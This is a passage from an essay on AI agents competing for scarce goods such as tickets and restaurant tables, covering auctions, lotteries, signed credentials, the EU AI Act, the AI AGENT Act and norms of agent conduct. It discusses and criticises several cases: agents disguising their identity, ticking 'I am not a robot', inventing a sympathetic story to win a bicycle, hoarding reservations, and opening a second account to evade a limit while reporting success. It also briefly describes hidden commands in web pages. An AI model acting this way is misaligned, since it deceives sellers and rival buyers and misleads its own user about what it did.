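Tomašev and colleagues would use such auctions for resources that agents share, such as computing power, data and priority in a queue, but they could also allocate concert tickets and restaurant tables. Suppose Bea and Carl each have 100 credits to spend over a season, and one ticket and one table come up for sale. Each goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Bea values the ticket at 70 credits and the table at 20, while Carl values the ticket at 30 and the table at 60.

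If their agents bid these amounts, Bea gets the ticket for 30 credits and keeps 70, and Carl gets the table for 20 and keeps 80. Each values their own bundle at 140 credits and the other's at 100, so neither would want to swap. Neither person's bank balance affects the result.

Now suppose Carl's agent misjudges how much he wants the table and bids only 15. Bea gets both goods for 45 credits and keeps 55. Carl gets neither and keeps his 100 credits. Bea's bundle would be worth 30 + 60 + 55 = 145 credits to him, so the result fails the envy test even though both people started with the same budget.

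Tomašev and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that more capable agents may bid more effectively. They also point out that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want to use one.

The organiser could solve much of the first problem by bidding for everyone. The economist Eric Budish developed a method for assigning students to courses, which the Wharton business school adopted in 2013. Students get nearly equal budgets of pretend money and state how much they want each course. A single program then finds prices and buys each student the best timetable they can afford. A good agent might still help someone state their preferences accurately, but it couldn't outbid anyone through better tactics.

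Equal budgets are most useful when people want different things. If all 100 learners care only about getting a driving test, they will all bid everything they have, and the organiser will have to break the tie by lottery. When priorities differ, the auction has an advantage over a lottery because it lets people show how much they want something without giving the rich more to spend.

### Making agent quality matter less

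How a market works affects how far one agent can get ahead. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a job market in which agents could do several jobs at once. The agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work. When the market had 64 kinds of job instead of one, with a separate reputation for each, agents shared the work much more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one participant gets nearly everything, fell from 0.70 to 0.24.

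When goods are scarce, the organiser can often remove most of the advantage by using a lottery or an ordered waiting list. If the landlord had accepted applications for a week and drawn lots among the suitable ones, Ivan would still have had a chance whether his agent took three minutes or three days.

Fixed prices do something similar for bargaining, since an agent can't haggle over them. Huang and Xiao's simulation shows how simpler pricing can reduce the value of having an assistant. When they handed control of the fees to a pricing tool, the share of cases in which companies charged no fees rose from 19% to 89%. Over the whole simulation, the saving from having an assistant fell from $10.40 to $5.10 a day, and there was no sign that people without assistants were worse off.

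These methods don't make everyone equal. An agent that reads hundreds of websites will find lotteries that its user's neighbours never hear about, and somebody who struggles with forms may still fail to enter. A baseline agent, a long entry period, a plain form and the option to apply by telephone could all help. The baseline agent would help much more here than in a race, because it would only have to submit one correct form and would not need to be better than anybody else's agent.

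## Whether agents should say what they are, and how they should behave

AI agents can still reach restaurants that take bookings by telephone to avoid bots on their booking pages. Dave Strauss, who co-owns the French restaurant Bouchon Racine in London, answers the phone himself from 11am every day. In November 2026 he told The Guardian about a call from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* that when Strauss asked whether it was a bot, it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it didn't argue back.

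The agent told the truth, but perhaps only because Strauss was suspicious enough to ask. Nobody knows how many restaurants have taken such calls without noticing. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), there are no comprehensive figures for Britain.

A month or so earlier, eBay had mistaken an agent for an intruder. Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out Instinct, the assistant that had polled Resy for the venture capitalist. He had just listed an old blazer for sale when eBay emailed him that someone might have got into his account. More than 20 new listings had appeared suspiciously fast. eBay removed them, reset his password and locked the account, according to Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026).

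### What an agent could disclose

An agent could identify itself by disclosing any of four things:

- that it is an AI
- that a real person has authorised it
- who that person is
- what it has come to do.

Strauss wanted to know whether an automated agent was involved. Knowing that would not have been enough to reassure eBay, because thieves use automated programs too. eBay needed evidence that Wennerberg had authorised the agent, and even then it might have blocked the agent because eBay had not approved it. A restaurant usually learns who the user is anyway, since a booking needs a name.

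Knowing an agent's purpose helps a site tell a shopper's agent from a program that copies pages to train AI models. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate that such copying produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. A site that can't tell them apart may block both.

A seller that limits how much each person can buy needs to know whether two agents are acting for the same person. In principle, it can find out without learning who that person is.

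### How signed credentials work

Programs usually tell a website what they are in a line of text, which anyone can fake. Comet's assistant presented itself as Chrome, for example. A digital signature is much harder to fake. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer creates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other on its own website.
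2. When the agent asks a shop for a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from details of the request, such as the shop's address and the time.
3. The shop looks up the public key and checks that the signature matches. Only someone with the private key could have produced it, and a copy is useless at another shop or after it expires.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. Engineers have since adapted it for bots under the name Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Visa used the same method that year in its Trusted Agent Protocol for shopping agents. Other agents are still unlabeled, including Instinct and, according to Amazon, Muse.

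This kind of signature shows which developer runs the agent, but not whether a user sent it. OAuth 2.0, an older standard that many websites use, can show that. The user logs in to the shop and approves a list of permissions, such as searching and ordering but not changing the delivery address. The shop then gives the agent a token, a string of characters that works only for those permissions and that the user can cancel. The agent never needs the password. If Wennerberg could have authorised Instinct this way, eBay would have had no reason to suspect a break-in. But the shop issues the tokens, so a shop that doesn't want agents can refuse to issue them.

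Pattison and colleagues also mention verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for signed statements from a body the site trusts. For instance, a licensing agency could issue one confirming that an agent's user holds a learner's licence.

No credential shows that an agent behaves well. An agent with a perfect signature could still check a page every 0.4 seconds.

### Disclosure by platforms

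Platforms also hide things from agents' users. A site may slow an agent down or show it an incomplete page, and the user may think the agent is bad or the tickets have sold out. Pattison and colleagues defend a transparency principle under which agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and platforms should disclose which agents they admit, which they block, and why.

Pattison and colleagues give two reasons why platforms should disclose that they are obstructing an agent. People who don't know about the obstruction can't sensibly choose an agent or decide whether to stay with the platform. People who do know can take their business elsewhere, which gives platforms a reason to treat agents reasonably. Pattison and colleagues also think that secret obstruction may already count as a deceptive practice under American consumer law.

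Amazon partly met this standard by telling Muse's users that it had not authorised the agent. Resy did worse if it didn't tell the venture capitalist that it had blocked him.

Platforms that offer scarce goods have a further reason to disclose which agents they admit, one that Pattison and colleagues don't discuss. Rival buyers need to know too. A diner who knows that Resy takes bookings through ChatGPT can use ChatGPT or choose to compete against it. Without knowing this, a diner can't be said to have accepted that competition.

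### What the law requires now

In the European Union, the agent that called Strauss would probably have had to tell him it was an AI without being asked. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists AI agents and voice assistants among the systems the article covers. Most of the Act's rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission (2026).

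There is an exception if it would be obvious to a reasonably informed person that they were dealing with an AI. According to another law firm, William Fry, the Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its non-binding guidelines. It would be unlikely to cover a voice realistic enough to make Strauss ask whether it was an AI.

The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, not the diner. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that the duty applies only if the provider intends the system to interact with people and the interaction is direct. An agent that fills in a booking form is dealing with a website, so Article 50(1) probably doesn't require it to identify itself, though it would have to if it booked the same table by telephone.

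California's law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale, according to the summary in GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026). The law concerns online communication, so it probably doesn't cover telephone calls, and an agent that says nothing about being artificial may not be misleading anyone. A bill that would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully about their identity died in the legislature, according to BillTrack50. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1609 in September 2026, but it deals with customer-service chatbots, which work for businesses, not their customers.

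### The AI AGENT Act

An American bill would go further and give identified agents a right to enter. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29 and introduced the bill on July 21. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee. The draft applies to online platforms with more than 50 million monthly American customers or subscribers, so it would cover Amazon but not a restaurant's own booking page.

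Customers of these platforms could appoint an agent to act for them "on the same terms as a user". The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC, and the platform would have to be able to verify that a request was made on a user's behalf. A platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, explain them to the provider and allow time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider could appeal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that, under the bill, agents would use a separate access route. The bill doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Comet's assistant does.

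The draft details an agent's duties, nearly all of which the agent owes to its user. The agent must protect the user's data, follow the user's directions, act with reasonable care and keep records. The draft does not require it to consider the other customers who want the same console.

Platforms may limit how often agents make requests or charge them for exceeding a threshold, but the limits and fees must be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk to the platform. If a large ticket site could easily handle a million agents, it might struggle to justify a limit meant to give fans who click by hand a fair chance. If a platform charges for extra requests, a wealthy user could pay to check more often. The draft says that agents get no greater rights of access than their users have. That rule should preserve a limit of six tickets per person, but it is less clear whether it would stop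 an agent from searching faster than any person could.

### The case against identification

An agent that identifies itself is easier to exclude. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and writing Wikipedia articles. When volunteer reviewers noticed it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues, who describe the case, think Wikipedia was entitled to ban it. But a developer could reasonably conclude that a better-disguised agent would have lasted longer. Perplexity had a similar reason not to label its assistant.

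A seller whose site recognises agents could also charge the agents' users more, perhaps guessing that people who delegate their shopping are richer or in a hurry. Warner's draft would restrict what large platforms charge for access, but few sites that sell scarce goods are that large.

This is a good argument for making platforms justify their bans, but a weaker excuse for an agent that disguises itself during a shortage. Hiding an agent from Amazon doesn't harm other shoppers when the customer is buying a toaster. But if thousands of people want 500 consoles, the seller can't hold everyone to the same conditions unless it knows which of them are using agents.

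Keeping quiet is also different from lying. People don't usually announce that they are using a screen reader or an ad blocker. An agent that works through an ordinary browser may send that browser's label without anyone intending to deceive the site, though the effect is much the same. But many sites ask visitors to tick a box that says "I am not a robot", and an agent that ticks it lies. Answering truthfully when asked seems a reasonable minimum, and the agent that called Strauss met it.

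Users could lose privacy too. Someone can now look up appointments at a fertility clinic without giving a name, and should not have to give one just because an agent does the search. Pattison and colleagues suggest that in such cases an agent should by default show that somebody has authorised it without revealing who.

That doesn't stop one person from sending fifty agents to enter a lottery. In "Personhood Credentials" (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed preventing this by having a trusted issuer give each person a single credential. The credential produces a different pseudonym on each website but always the same one on a given site. A ticket seller could see that two entries came from one person, but could not name that person or find their account at a restaurant. The scheme depends on an issuer that people trust and that can check everyone, including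 people without passports. It also can't stop someone from paying a stranger to use their credential.

### Whom silence deceives

If an agent doesn't say that it is an AI, the seller may believe it is dealing with a person. The agent doesn't usually deceive rival buyers directly, because it sends them no message. They see only that the table has gone, as they would if a person had taken it.

Hiding an agent can still make other buyers' beliefs false. Suppose again that Amazon announces a console sale without agents, and Sam secretly uses one. Sam tells Nadia nothing, but by hiding his agent he makes Amazon's assurance to her untrue.

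If the sale is open to agents, the disguise makes no difference to Nadia, because she would lose the console to a labelled agent too. Labelling an agent doesn't excuse its other conduct. An openly identified agent that holds four tables for one dinner wrongs other diners as much as a disguised one does.

An agent can deceive rivals directly if it talks to them. Suppose several people in a group chat want a second-hand bicycle, and Sam's agent writes, "I've been looking for one since my accident. Could you let me have this?" If there was no accident, the agent has lied. Even if there was, the others may give up the bicycle because they think they are talking to Sam. They might have been less willing to give it up for a program that could send the same message to a hundred other groups.

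### Six norms of conduct

Rival buyers depend more on how agents behave, since it helps them so little to know that a competitor is an agent. Sellers, lawmakers and researchers have proposed limits on that behavior, some of which put the agent's user at very little disadvantage.

Organisers set limits of one entry per person, as the Department of Homeland Security did in its reformed visa lottery. The limit must apply to the user and not to each agent. The journalist who wanted a table at Sun Moon Studio asked both Muse and Dots to get one, and someone who did the same with a lottery could enter twice by accident. Keeping to one entry instead of fifty would lower Max's chance of a prize by nearly 90 percentage points, but he was never entitled to that advantage.

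Website operators are the main advocates of limits on polling. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. A limit can leave the user almost as well off. Suppose, as before, that a returned table stays free for three minutes. An agent that checks every three minutes will find it, just as one that checks every 18 seconds will, and will generate a tenth of the traffic. But if a rival's agent checks every 18 seconds, the slower agent will get to the table first only about one time in twenty. Users therefore have little reason to adopt a limit alone, though they have good reason to want one that binds everyone.

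Restaurants and shops want customers not to hold goods they don't intend to use. This norm limits users' freedom to put off a decision, and it can conflict with the safeguard of making agents ask before they buy. An agent that has to ask has a reason to reserve the item while it waits for an answer. If its user is asleep, the reservation could keep the item from other shoppers all night. Meta's agent kept an item from them for hours at The RealReal. An agent could instead make one reservation and let it lapse if the user hasn't answered. The user would sometimes lose the item, as people who take too long to decide already do.

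Promptly releasing reservations that are no longer needed is the norm agents could most easily follow better than people do. Many people forget to cancel a table, or put off the call because it is awkward. An agent could ask its user at noon whether they still want the table at eight, and cancel it within a second if they don't. The user gives up almost nothing, unless the agent needs to read their calendar to know when to ask.

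Agents should also respect posted limits, such as a limit of six tickets. Both Warner's draft and Pattison and colleagues support this. Respecting a limit can hurt people, as it did the family of eight that left two grandparents at home. An agent that can't meet a request within the limit should tell its user instead of opening a second account and reporting success. The user can then ask the seller for an exception.

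Finally, agents should stop when told, as Amazon's conditions require and Strauss demanded. But the agent that annoyed Strauss might belong to a service with thousands of users, and another user might ask it for a table at Bouchon Racine the next day. To stop the calls, the developer would have to keep a list of businesses that don't want them and apply it to all users. Most users could phone the restaurant themselves, but for someone who can't speak, the agent may be the only practical way to call. A restaurant should make an exception for that person or offer another way to book.

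### What developers tell their agents

Users may never learn how often their agents check a page or what they say on the phone, so much depends on the developers' rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people Claude acts for from everyone else it encounters. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and that a good professional does not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf.

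These rules would require Claude to give Strauss a truthful answer. They give less guidance about a rival diner, whom Claude never meets. The rule against harming third parties can't forbid every win that leaves someone worse off, or Claude could never book the last table. The constitution suggests asking what policies one would want a broader class of similar agents to follow. This is close to Kant's test, and it suits polling well, since thousands of copies of Claude might be checking the same page.

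OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the version current at the end of 2025, its main honesty rule was not to mislead the user. It also required agents to obey the law, stay within the scope of a task and limit side effects. Its examples of side effects were mostly things the user might not want, such as an unexpected purchase or a deleted file. That kind of side effect doesn't include taking a table from another diner, because the user wanted the table.

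Both companies tell their models to treat instructions from outsiders, including text on a web page, as information rather than orders. This protects users from attackers who hide commands in a page to make an agent send them money. But "never call me again" is also an instruction from an outsider. Although the agent need not obey it as it would its user's instructions, it should recognise that Strauss is entitled to decide who may call his restaurant.

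Meta's launch announcement for Muse emphasised the user's control, including approval before each purchase. British regulators also focused on users when they spoke to Meta before the British launch. The competition regulator got Muse's terms changed to protect consumers, Business Quarter reports. The data regulator mentioned people other than users only as people whose personal information Muse might handle. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data regulator, according to The Insider.

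Requiring approval can stop Muse from buying a second table its user doesn't want, but it doesn't help other diners if the user wants to keep both tables until Saturday afternoon.
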